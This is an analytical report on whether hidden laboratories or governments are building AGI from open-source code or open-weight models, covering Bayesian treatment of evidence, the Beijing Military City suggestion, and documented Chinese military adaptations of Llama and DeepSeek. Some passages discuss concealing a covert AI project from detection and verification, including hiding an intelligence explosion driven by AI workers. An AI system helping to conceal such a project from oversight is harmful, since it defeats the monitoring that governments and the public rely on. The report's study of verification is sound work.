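# Whether secret laboratories and governments are building AGI from open-source code

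## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it more or less publicly. They announce models, sell access to them and publish reports on their risks. Some people believe that secret laboratories or unacknowledged government programmes are also building AGI, starting from code or models that anyone can download.

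Researchers who study how to police AI take the possibility of secret projects seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists how much risk such projects pose among its open questions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check that countries respect limits on AI research, including a group for covert projects. But the catalogue deals with cheating under a future international agreement, not with a programme that exists today.

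### Four statements in one

The belief bundles together four statements:

1. A hidden actor exists.
2. That actor is trying to build AGI, and not some narrower tool.
3. It is building on public code or public models.
4. It has got somewhere, meaning that its system is close to AGI or at least matches the best known ones.

Each part of the claim can be true while others are false. An intelligence agency that secretly adapts a downloaded model to sort intercepted messages is using public material, but it is not trying to build AGI. A hobbyist who posts a design for a thinking machine is trying to build AGI with public code, but not in secret. A secret laboratory could also try to build AGI for ten years and fail.

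Evidence for one statement therefore does little to support the rest, and the four together can't be more probable than the least probable one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that a hidden actor exists, and that each later statement has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

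People who have thought about the question hold four main positions:

- Hidden programmes are already building AGI, with public code or models as their raw material.
- States do use public models in secret, but they adapt them for limited jobs.
- Governments have no comparable AI of their own and depend on the companies for it.
- The advanced work that the public cannot see is going on inside known companies.

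The last three can all be true at once. An army might adapt a public model for one task and rent a company's model for another, while the company keeps a stronger one to itself.

### AGI, public code and computing power

Whether anybody "has AGI" depends a good deal on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, but the scores show that, under this standard, strength in one area does not make up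 for a gap in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, also finds that the 2025 systems fall short, because the standard requires parity across all ten abilities.

Other definitions are looser or emphasize different things. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says AGI should be able to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can. The paper rejects such comparisons with humans and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. If a hidden laboratory had had a copy of GPT-5 in 2025, that would have been remarkable, but the model would not have been AGI by the well-educated-adult standard.

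"Open-source code" is just as ambiguous. It can mean open-source AGI code, which is published program code intended as a design for a general mind, such as OpenCog or Mind.Forth. It can also mean an open-weight model, a trained model whose numerical parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and run. Publishing the weights does not make a model open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires the code that prepared the data and trained the model, the training data that the developer may legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who tried out the definition found that OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI, met it. They found that Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, which anyone can download, did not meet it because of missing components or restrictive legal terms.

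A secret laboratory that has only a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data. It cannot repeat the original training, because it lacks the training code and data.

Using open-source tools such as PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, should not count as "building on open-source code". These tools are standard in AI research, so counting them would make the third statement true of almost any AI laboratory, secret or not. The statement is informative only if it means that public designs or public weights supply a large part of the system's ability.

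Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* gives a similar formal definition. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

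FLOP measure work done, while chips differ in how fast they do it. To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, does the conversion like this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

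Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This figure is based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

If an H100 in a working cluster sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, ten thousand of them perform 4 × 10^18 per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With a tenth of the chips, the same job takes about ten months. A hidden programme can therefore use fewer chips for longer, but its rivals keep advancing in the meantime.

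### Covert, classified and unreleased

People often use "secret" for three different situations. A covert programme's existence is hidden. A classified programme's content is secret, but its existence may be public. An unreleased model is one that a known company uses internally but has not offered to the public.

The American military distinguishes quite precisely between covert and classified work. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) describes a special access programme as a set of safeguards stricter than those normally used for information at the same level of secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) explained that officials may admit that an "acknowledged" programme exists, whereas the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is itself classified. Timber Wind, a project for a nuclear-powered rocket to be used in missile defence, is an example of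 covert work because it was once unacknowledged. The A-12, a naval aircraft, is an example of classified work because its multi-billion-dollar failure became public while much of its technology stayed secret. The rules allow eight senior members of the congressional defence committees to know about even the most closely held programmes, which are called "waived".

A programme can be secret from some people and known to others. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Similarly, a foreign intelligence service may already know about a programme that the public has never heard of.

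Anthropic's "Model 2" is a recent example of a system that is unreleased but not secret. The company described it in an August 2026 risk report, and it appears to be stronger than Anthropic's top public model. Staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic added that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Because the company has publicly disclosed Model 2, it would be a mistake to cite it as proof of a covert programme.

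### Which evidence counts for most

The kinds of evidence that could bear on the claim differ greatly in strength. They appear below from strongest to weakest, based on how many of the four statements each can settle and how hard each is to explain away.

Documents are the first evidence to look for, because a contract, a budget line or an internal report can show who the actor is, what the goal is and which model the work started from. Few other sources can show all three. In March 2026 an accidental data leak exposed a new Anthropic model that the company had not announced. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Secret government programmes also leave records. The US Department of Defense requires a top-level signature for each new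 special access programme, annual reviews, and a central register of who has access. Documents can be forged or describe plans that nobody carried out, so confirmation like Anthropic's makes them much stronger evidence.

Hardware and sites rank next, because large-scale training needs chips, buildings and power. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace at some point. They compare the power use of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list ways to find such sites, from sales records and building permits to satellite images and electricity data, and find that most of them work less well for smaller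 sites. Finding a building does not establish its purpose, since a steady load of ten megawatts could come from an AI cluster, a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. Physical evidence can be strong evidence that a hidden actor exists and has the means, but it is nearly useless for showing whether the work began with public code.

Testimony can fill that gap, since people know what they are working on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and formal interviews among the ways to learn how capable a secret AI project is. An engineer's account is strong evidence if the engineer worked on the system and can describe details that others can check. A second-hand story from someone who cannot say where it came from is almost worthless as evidence, and rumours about secret government AI tend to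 be of this kind.

Unexplained capabilities are weaker evidence still. A hidden AGI would explain a cyberattack or scientific result that seems beyond every known AI system, but so would a talented team, a stolen model or quiet access to a company's unreleased one. It is also hard for outsiders to judge what is beyond every known system, since even developers sometimes have trouble measuring their own models. In the report that Axios covered, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering gains in ability.

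The weakest kind of evidence is inference from motive, which holds that since AGI would bring enormous power, and states and rich men want power, somebody must be building it in secret. *Risk spectrum for undisclosed AGI development and deployment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues in this way. It puts the chance of a state secretly holding AGI as a national security asset at about 20–25%, arguing that states already run secret AI programmes. It puts the chance of a company keeping one to itself at about 35–40%, arguing that corporate secrecy is normal and legal. The post gives six such scenarios, and their ranges add up to between 90% and 115%. If the scenarios exclude one another, that leaves at most a 10% chance that no hidden AGI appears.

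Motive is some evidence, since nobody builds a vast secret project without one. But actors who tried and failed, or who never started, can have the same motive. Reasoning from motive has also misled well-informed people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the rush to build the bomb on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, and adds that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese progress in AI.

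### What silence is worth

If no strong evidence of a hidden programme has turned up, believers can argue that a well-kept secret would leave none, and sceptics can argue that somebody would have noticed by now. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight each argument deserves.

Suppose a hidden AGI programme exists in 100 of 1,000 equally likely possible worlds, so the starting probability, or prior, is 10%. If a real programme had an 80% chance of being noticed by now, people would have noticed it in 80 of those 100 worlds and missed it in 20. In the other 900 worlds, there is no programme to notice. That makes 920 worlds where nobody has noticed a programme, and one exists in 20 of them. If nobody has noticed a programme, the probability that one exists therefore falls from 10% to about 2.2% (20 ÷ 920).

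Now lower the chance of notice to 30%. People miss the programme in 70 worlds, and 70 ÷ 970 is about 7.2%. The same silence that cut the probability by more than three quarters in the first case has barely moved it in the second. In general, with a prior *p* and a chance of notice *d*:

P(programme, given silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Chance that a real programme would have been noticed | Probability after silence, prior 10% | Probability after silence, prior 50% |
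|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 41% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Better-studied fields have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models secret bomb programmes and those trying to detect them, assumes a 50% chance of detection when the two sides' technologies are evenly matched.

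The calculation also leaves out false alarms, meaning convincing reports of a programme in worlds that don't have one. If these appeared in 10% of such worlds, silence would be slightly weaker evidence against a programme, and the two results would rise from 2.2% and 7.2% to 2.4% and 8.0%. False alarms weaken positive reports much more. If a real programme had an 80% chance of being noticed, 80 worlds would contain a true report and 90 a false one, so a convincing report would be right less than half the time.

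The value of *d* also varies between programmes. It depends on how many chips and people the work needs, how long it has been going on, and who has been looking. Outsiders have had many chances to detect a cluster of 100,000 chips that has run for three years, but very few to detect a few dozen people who began last spring with a downloaded model. A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence against the smaller project.

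## The case that hidden programmes are already building AGI

The belief that somebody is already building AGI in secret rests on four arguments:

- AGI would give its first owner such a large advantage that secrecy pays.
- States have hidden very large projects before.
- Public code costs nothing, and anyone can copy it without leaving a trace.
- A competent secret programme would leave no public sign.

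The people making these arguments include an amateur programmer, writers on internet forums and an analyst of Chinese affairs. They mean different things by hidden AI, and some make much weaker claims than that hidden programmes are already building AGI.

### Why secrecy would pay

The most careful argument about secrecy is about the near future, and focuses on companies more than states. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would happen once AI systems could do most AI research themselves and so improve very quickly. The owner of such a system would have reason to hide it, because rivals might race harder if they knew, foreign spies might try to steal it, and the owner's government might shut the work down or take it over.

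The post's argument is that a few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which cannot leave the building and whose memories the owner can erase. This is its answer to the usual objection that too many people would know about a hidden programme. Construction need not reveal the project either, because most of it would happen before the breakthrough and a data centre running secret research agents looks much like one that serves customers.

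Even so, the post rates a secret breakthrough of this kind as somewhat unlikely. Foreign intelligence services might notice it. The post's central guess at the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, which is hard to raise from investors without a product to show them. One commenter doubted that small, isolated groups would make such a breakthrough, since any sudden gains would probably go to the largest developers.

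The argument also gives little support to the belief that a hidden programme has been running for years. Using AI workers helps keep a programme secret only once they are good enough to replace most of the human researchers. A laboratory that began trying to build AGI in 2020 would still have needed a large human staff.

Turchin (2018) argues in *Narrow AI Nanny* that an intelligence agency of a nuclear power would always be ahead of public knowledge. Such an agency has money, data and computers, and it can read everything that open researchers publish, while no law obliges it to publish anything in return. The essay notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, had about 40,000 staff and a budget of about $10 billion, and cites a press report that the CIA ran 137 AI projects.

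But Turchin is writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for jobs such as surveillance, codebreaking or war planning. In the essay's scenario, an agency uses these systems to gain control of the world and then stops others from building AGI. The essay supports the idea that a hidden actor uses public research, but not that this actor is building AGI.

Reading every published paper does not guarantee an agency a lead. The agency may lack the engineers and chips to use the research, and it does not know what companies have kept to themselves.

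A reader who had worked in cryptography told Turchin that people in that field generally thought the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. Turchin asked whether the same was true in AI, in which case the agency should be close to AGI. The reader saw no reason to think so, because the NSA had mostly recruited pure mathematicians rather than the engineers and programmers that AI needs. The reader also thought that the NSA's mathematicians largely ignored academic work, which counts against the theory that the agency gets ahead by absorbing it. An agency decades ahead in AI would have little need for Anthropic's models, but the NSA has since begun using one, Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*.

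Believers also point to past government secrets. The LessWrong post with six scenarios of undisclosed AGI cites the Manhattan Project and Room 641A, a room in a San Francisco telephone building where the NSA had access to internet traffic. These cases answer the objection that a state couldn't hide something this big, at least for a while, but they don't show that any state is hiding AGI now.

### States that pursue AGI in the open

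China is open about wanting AGI, contrary to the argument from motive, which assumes that a state that wants AGI will hide the fact. In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper ran a full-page article on how AGI would change warfare, available in English as *PLA Daily translation* (2026). The city government and the science ministry back the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used public sources to identify 30 Chinese institutions working on general AI or related research, in an earlier report listed in the center's *Wuhan's AI Development*.

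Analysts disagree about how much China's leadership cares about AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. A contributor to *Comprehensive up-to-date resources on the Chinese Communist*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks start-up founders dream of AGI while policymakers put practical gains first. Either way, outsiders can learn from Chinese institutions' own publications that they are working towards AGI. China could also be running a covert programme, but its wish for AGI is not evidence of one, because it already pursues that goal through public programmes.

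*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, treats a US government project as something that does not exist yet. It discusses how to set one up and protect it from Chinese spying. The project would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and some of the infrastructure would take years to deliver. This is only modest evidence against an existing American programme, because the specialists may not have known about one, or may have known and kept quiet.

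### Free code and who took it

Arthur T. Murray spent decades giving away code for an artificial mind. A self-described independent scholar in Seattle who died in 2024, he called himself Mentifex, a made-up Latin word for "mindmaker". He began writing the program on a Commodore Amiga computer in July 1993. In late 1994 he announced on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, that it had produced its first thought. He later wrote a version in the programming language Forth, called Mind.Forth, and another that ran in a web browser.

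In *Mind proposes common AI algorithm*, Murray (2001) offered the code to the 354 open-source AI projects then on SourceForge, a software-sharing site, and told them to "use whatever you can". The code was in the public domain, so anyone could use it without paying, asking permission or giving credit.

A secret laboratory could therefore have used Murray's code, and he came close to suggesting that somebody might. Writing as Mentifex in *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots*, he compared the program to a genie that had escaped its bottle and wrote that other programmers might make their own versions and "try to conceal the AI". He also advised readers whose "nation or corporation" wanted to install it on a satellite or a moon base.

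These are speculations and invitations, and Murray does not claim in the manual that any government uses his code. In *The AI Mind FAQ* he lists one program derived from it, by a hobbyist named Frank J. Russo, who ran it on a public website. In 2009 he joked that the government would restrict 64-bit chips once it realised what hobbyists could do with them, which gives little reason to think he believed it was already running his program.

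Murray believed that the browser version was spreading widely, based partly on the logs of a visitor counter. Such logs show only that a computer loaded a page, and a visit from a defence ministry would suggest curiosity at most. Nobody can trace the copying of public code, which would help a secret project, but there would also be no traces if no secret project had ever wanted the code.

Murray also made dated predictions, which is unusual in this field. Murray (1998) assured his Usenet critics that he would create a genuine robot AI that year or go on to other things. He continued the same project and eventually said it had reached "True AI" in January 2008. In the manual he then forecast human-level AI for 2010 and superintelligence for 2012. The program that was supposed to lead to this accepted three-word sentences such as "cats eat fish", and Murray himself called its thinking very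 primitive. His failed forecasts are evidence against a hidden AGI built from his code, since he could not get the code close to that level himself.

Ben Goertzel leads the OpenCog Foundation, which is named after OpenCog, a better-known open-source design for a general mind. According to *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, he thinks AGI is more likely to benefit humanity if people develop it openly than if a few corporations, governments or armies control it. This is a view about who should control AGI, not a report that somebody has secretly built it from OpenCog.

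A company called Integral Mind makes the much bolder claim that it has a working AGI, "previously available only to the US Government", which the Department of Defense and its research agency DARPA have vetted extensively. EEJournal, an electronics magazine, reported this but cautioned that it would be impressive *if* true. The claim is easy to check, because the department could confirm the contracts and independent testers could try the system on a broad set of human abilities. But it comes from the company that owns the product. The company also describes the technology as its own invention, so even if the claim were true, the system would not be an AGI made from public code.

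*Sick of the 2022 Origin Myth* (McGill, 2026) takes the most extreme position, that machine intelligence has been part of civilisation for more than two thousand years and that its disclosure to the public has been managed. McGill's early example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that used gears to calculate the positions of the sun and moon. If such a device counts as machine intelligence, then machine intelligence is that old, but the claim is no longer about AGI.

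### Beijing Military City

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has suggested that a vast military complex near Beijing could hide a data centre for building AGI. His is the only one of these claims with a precise location.

The complex itself is well documented. The Financial Times reported on it on 30 January 2025, according to SAN's *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. Satellite images showed a site of about 1,500 acres, 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing, with at least 100 cranes at work. Construction seems to have begun in mid-2024, and guards turned the newspaper's reporters away, according to a summary in Asia Times. Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* adds that signs warned against drones and photography. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) reports that Renny Babiarz,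 a former US government satellite image analyst, saw signs of several possible underground facilities with passages between them.

Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, gives these reasons for suspicion:

- **Space:** The site has room for an enormous data centre and could expand, for example onto a nearby golf course.
- **A single campus:** Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, and distance slows them down. One huge site is therefore better than several far apart.
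- **Underground works:** Satellites can't see what is inside them.
- **Water:** Qinglong Lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat.
- **Cover:** A command centre justifies heavy security and gives officials a believable explanation for it.

Webster acknowledges that this proves little. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and he describes his search as preliminary and non-specialist. He thinks the complex probably serves as a command centre, whatever else it may contain. But he adds that if the Chinese Communist Party were committed to a covert AGI programme, "it would seek to conceal any evidence".

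The people journalists asked about the site offered several other explanations, none of which mentioned AI. A former senior US intelligence official expected it to replace the ageing wartime command centre in the Western Hills, and an unnamed China researcher thought it could only be a doomsday bunker. *Beijing Military City*, a thread on a forum about secret military projects, reproduces both comments from the Financial Times. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a think tank in Taipei, told the media that it looked more like an administrative complex or a large training base.

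Most of Webster's reasons show only that the site could be used to train AGI. The guards, the tunnels and the official cover story would all be there even if the complex were only a command centre. If they are as likely at a command centre as at a data centre, they should not change anybody's estimate of which one it is. Space and water favour a data centre slightly, though a large base may just happen to be near a lake. The argument for a single campus explains why a state that wanted to train AGI would choose a big site, but not why it would choose this one.

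Webster's argument lacks evidence of things that a data centre needs and a bunker does not, above all a very large supply of electricity and many thousands of AI chips. Even that evidence would not show what the chips were for, and Webster offers no evidence that public code is involved.

### Making the claim testable

Webster is right that a covert programme would hide its traces. This could explain a lack of evidence, but it is not evidence that such a programme exists. Turchin goes further and argues that searching public data for the most serious projects is useless because they are bound to be secret.

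It is even harder to find evidence against the LessWrong scenarios. In one, a state with AGI releases weaker models to disguise its strength. In another, a company keeps its AGI for internal use while customers see only small improvements to its products. A mediocre Chinese model or a minor software update would therefore fit the theory, just as a breakthrough would. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post suggested that a laboratory might also stage false leaks so that nobody would believe a real one. On that view, a debunked rumour could also be taken as a sign of a hidden programme.

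Probability theory does not allow a claim to gain from every possible result. For a claim *H* and a possible finding *E*:

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* if *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* if not *E*)

The probability before a search must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if finding something would raise the probability, searching and not finding it must lower it.

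Suppose somebody gives Webster's idea a 5% chance of being true. They also see a 5% chance of finding a giant power supply at the site, which would raise their estimate to 60%. If they look and don't find one, their estimate has to fall to about 2%, because 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.021 ≈ 0.05. Their estimate could stay at 5% after finding nothing only if finding the power supply would also leave it at 5%.

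A fair test of Webster's suggestion about Beijing Military City would specify in advance which signs to look for and a deadline. Even an underground data centre needs electricity and has to release its heat. If a very large one is going into the complex, new power lines and substations far bigger than a command centre needs should appear, unless the site generates its own power, which would require a plant and fuel. If the lake carries away the heat, it should be warmer than similar lakes nearby, most visibly in winter. If none of these signs has appeared a few years after the buildings are finished, the suggestion should lose most of its credibility.

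The general claim is harder to test because it names no place, but believers could still name the country, the public code or model the project started from, and a date by which it should have produced something outsiders can check. The owner of a system well ahead of every company's should eventually stop relying on those companies for its most demanding work. A project with hundreds of staff should at some point produce a defector or whistleblower with evidence beyond their own account. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post suggested that such a person would need to bring the system's own research results, logs of it at work, or a large body of internal correspondence.

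## The case that states adapt public models for limited uses

Armies and police forces build on AI models that anyone can download. Research papers, patents and purchasing notices show this in detail, mostly for China, so the evidence is much firmer than it is for hidden AGI programmes. The documents describe adapting a public model to one or a few tasks, such as summarising foreign news, helping drones track targets or drafting police reports.

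### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to answer questions on military subjects. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

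Reuters identified the base model as Llama 2, but the details in Cheung (2024), *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, fit the original Llama better. They include a training set of one trillion tokens (word fragments) and a Meta paper from February 2023. In either case, Meta had released stronger models by the time the story broke.

Cheung calls low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a crucial technique in the Chinese Llama projects. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

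adapted matrix = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. *B* might have 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* might have 8 rows and 5,000 columns. Together, *B* and *A* contain 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as *W*, and training changes only these. A small team can therefore adapt a model that it could not have trained from scratch, but nearly all of the adapted model's general ability still comes from the original developer's work.

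According to Reuters, ChatBIT outperformed models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung explains that the 90% figure came from claims about Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama, which the researchers had compared with ChatBIT. But Vicuna's developers had compared their model with ChatGPT, using GPT-4 only as the judge.

ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores based on how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Training on military text makes a model more likely to use the expected phrases, even if it reasons no better. In one of the researchers' examples, ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. This is decent evidence that ChatBIT knew more about military matters than a general chatbot of the same size, but not that it came close to GPT-4. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities,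 and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised, since Llama's terms prohibited military use and espionage. It added that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 military dialogues in ChatBIT's training data "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

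Meta had a reason to play the case down, because it was defending its practice of publishing models. Pineau's comparison is also a little unfair, because fine-tuning normally needs far less data than the original training, and ChatBIT already benefited from Llama's training. But Meta was right that ChatBIT was a modest project.

Other Chinese organisations were experimenting with Llama at about the same time. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program that learned by trial and error made rapid adjustments. In one simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25–31%. Researchers at an institute of the arms maker Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in exercises. Police in Yueqing, a city in eastern China, were studying how such models could summarise reports and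 sort incidents.

Reporters and analysts did not need a leak to discover any of this, because the researchers had published it themselves.

### The move to Chinese models

In 2025, DeepSeek became the public model that Chinese military buyers named most often. According to the Taipei Times, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders (public invitations to bid) from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens over six months. Reuters had an early copy but could not verify all of the tenders in it. The PLA's purchasing website posts around 25,000 notices a day, so even several dozen tenders are a tiny share.

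Open-weight models appeal to militaries because a unit can run one on its own computers with no internet connection, so its questions never reach the company that made the model. The unit also needs no permission, and it can have a contractor adapt the model without buying anything from the developer. A tender that names DeepSeek is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek helped. However, a US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

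Two other groups have published details of individual notices. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on three years of PLA purchasing documents. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China examined other notices for a joint report in November 2026. IANS described that report in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

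| Date of notice | Public models named | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Running on a military office network, with local adaptation | IANS |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis, image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
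| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Development work for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network without internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Drafting and checking medical records, assisting with clinical decisions | IANS |

The laboratory behind the May 2025 notice also wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. These are enough to run or fine-tune the two models in the notice, but far too few to train a frontier model. At the speed assumed in the first section, they would need about 50 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

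The name "DeepSeek-70B" is also slightly misleading. DeepSeek made its model of that size by taking a copy of Meta's Llama and training it further on answers from its own R1 model. The laboratory was therefore probably planning to use a modified American model.

Each group also describes a notice for a cyber range, a training ground where personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems. McFaul and Bresnick date theirs to March 2025 and attribute it to a unit in Anhui Province. The House committees' notice is dated 10 July. Both notices include a request for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may well belong to the same project and should not count as two independent cases. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

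Some developers make much bolder claims. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Beihang University filed a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University announced that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

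Reuters could not verify the Xi'an result or establish whether anyone had built all the products in the documents. A rate of 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds is more than 200 per second. A large language model usually needs several seconds to write even a short analysis. Unless the researchers had a very large number of chips, ordinary simulation software probably processed most of the scenarios.

The Jamestown Foundation reports that specialists at the Chinese army's artillery and air defence academy found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned vehicles. They also found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Most police projects were still pilots, and officers mainly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

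### Nine thousand requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA wants AI to do. The researchers, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese originals.

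The requests covered a wide range of jobs, including:

- **Analysis and planning:** predicting social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data, and translating Ukrainian documents.
- **Finding targets:** recognising submarines from sonar data, tracking ships and seeing through camouflage.
- **Surveillance:** identifying people in masks, following at least 350 vehicles at once and screening the online activity of thousands of people.
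- **Influence:** generating fake video and audio from a library of samples, with source material in at least ten languages.
- **Drones:** controlling more than 80 aircraft at the same time over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The researchers take this as a sign that the requests were for experiments and prototypes. They could not tell which projects had produced anything that worked.

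The study is better evidence that the PLA seeks AI for narrow purposes than that it adapts public models. It counts a request as AI-related if the product supports almost any kind of AI or autonomous system, including robots and virtual reality equipment. A downloadable chatbot would be little help with many of the requested jobs, such as cleaning up sonar signals, so it would be wrong to cite the study as 9,000 cases of the PLA adapting public models. The period covered ended just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the study misses most of the interest that followed.

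DataExa, a software company in Xiamen, sells a military language model called Tianji, which it launched in 2023, according to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. This article in the newsletter China: Technosphere seems to rely largely on the company's own material. Tianji answers military questions, plans missions, allocates forces, optimises operations and compiles intelligence. The newsletter names 16 military bodies as DataExa customers. One regional command reportedly uses Tianji to organise ammunition transport.

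The article also reports that a command centre used Tianji to cut its attack sequence to eight seconds. The sequence consists of assessing a threat, assigning a target, attacking and assessing the damage. Few weapons could reach their targets in that time, so the figure probably covers only the computing.

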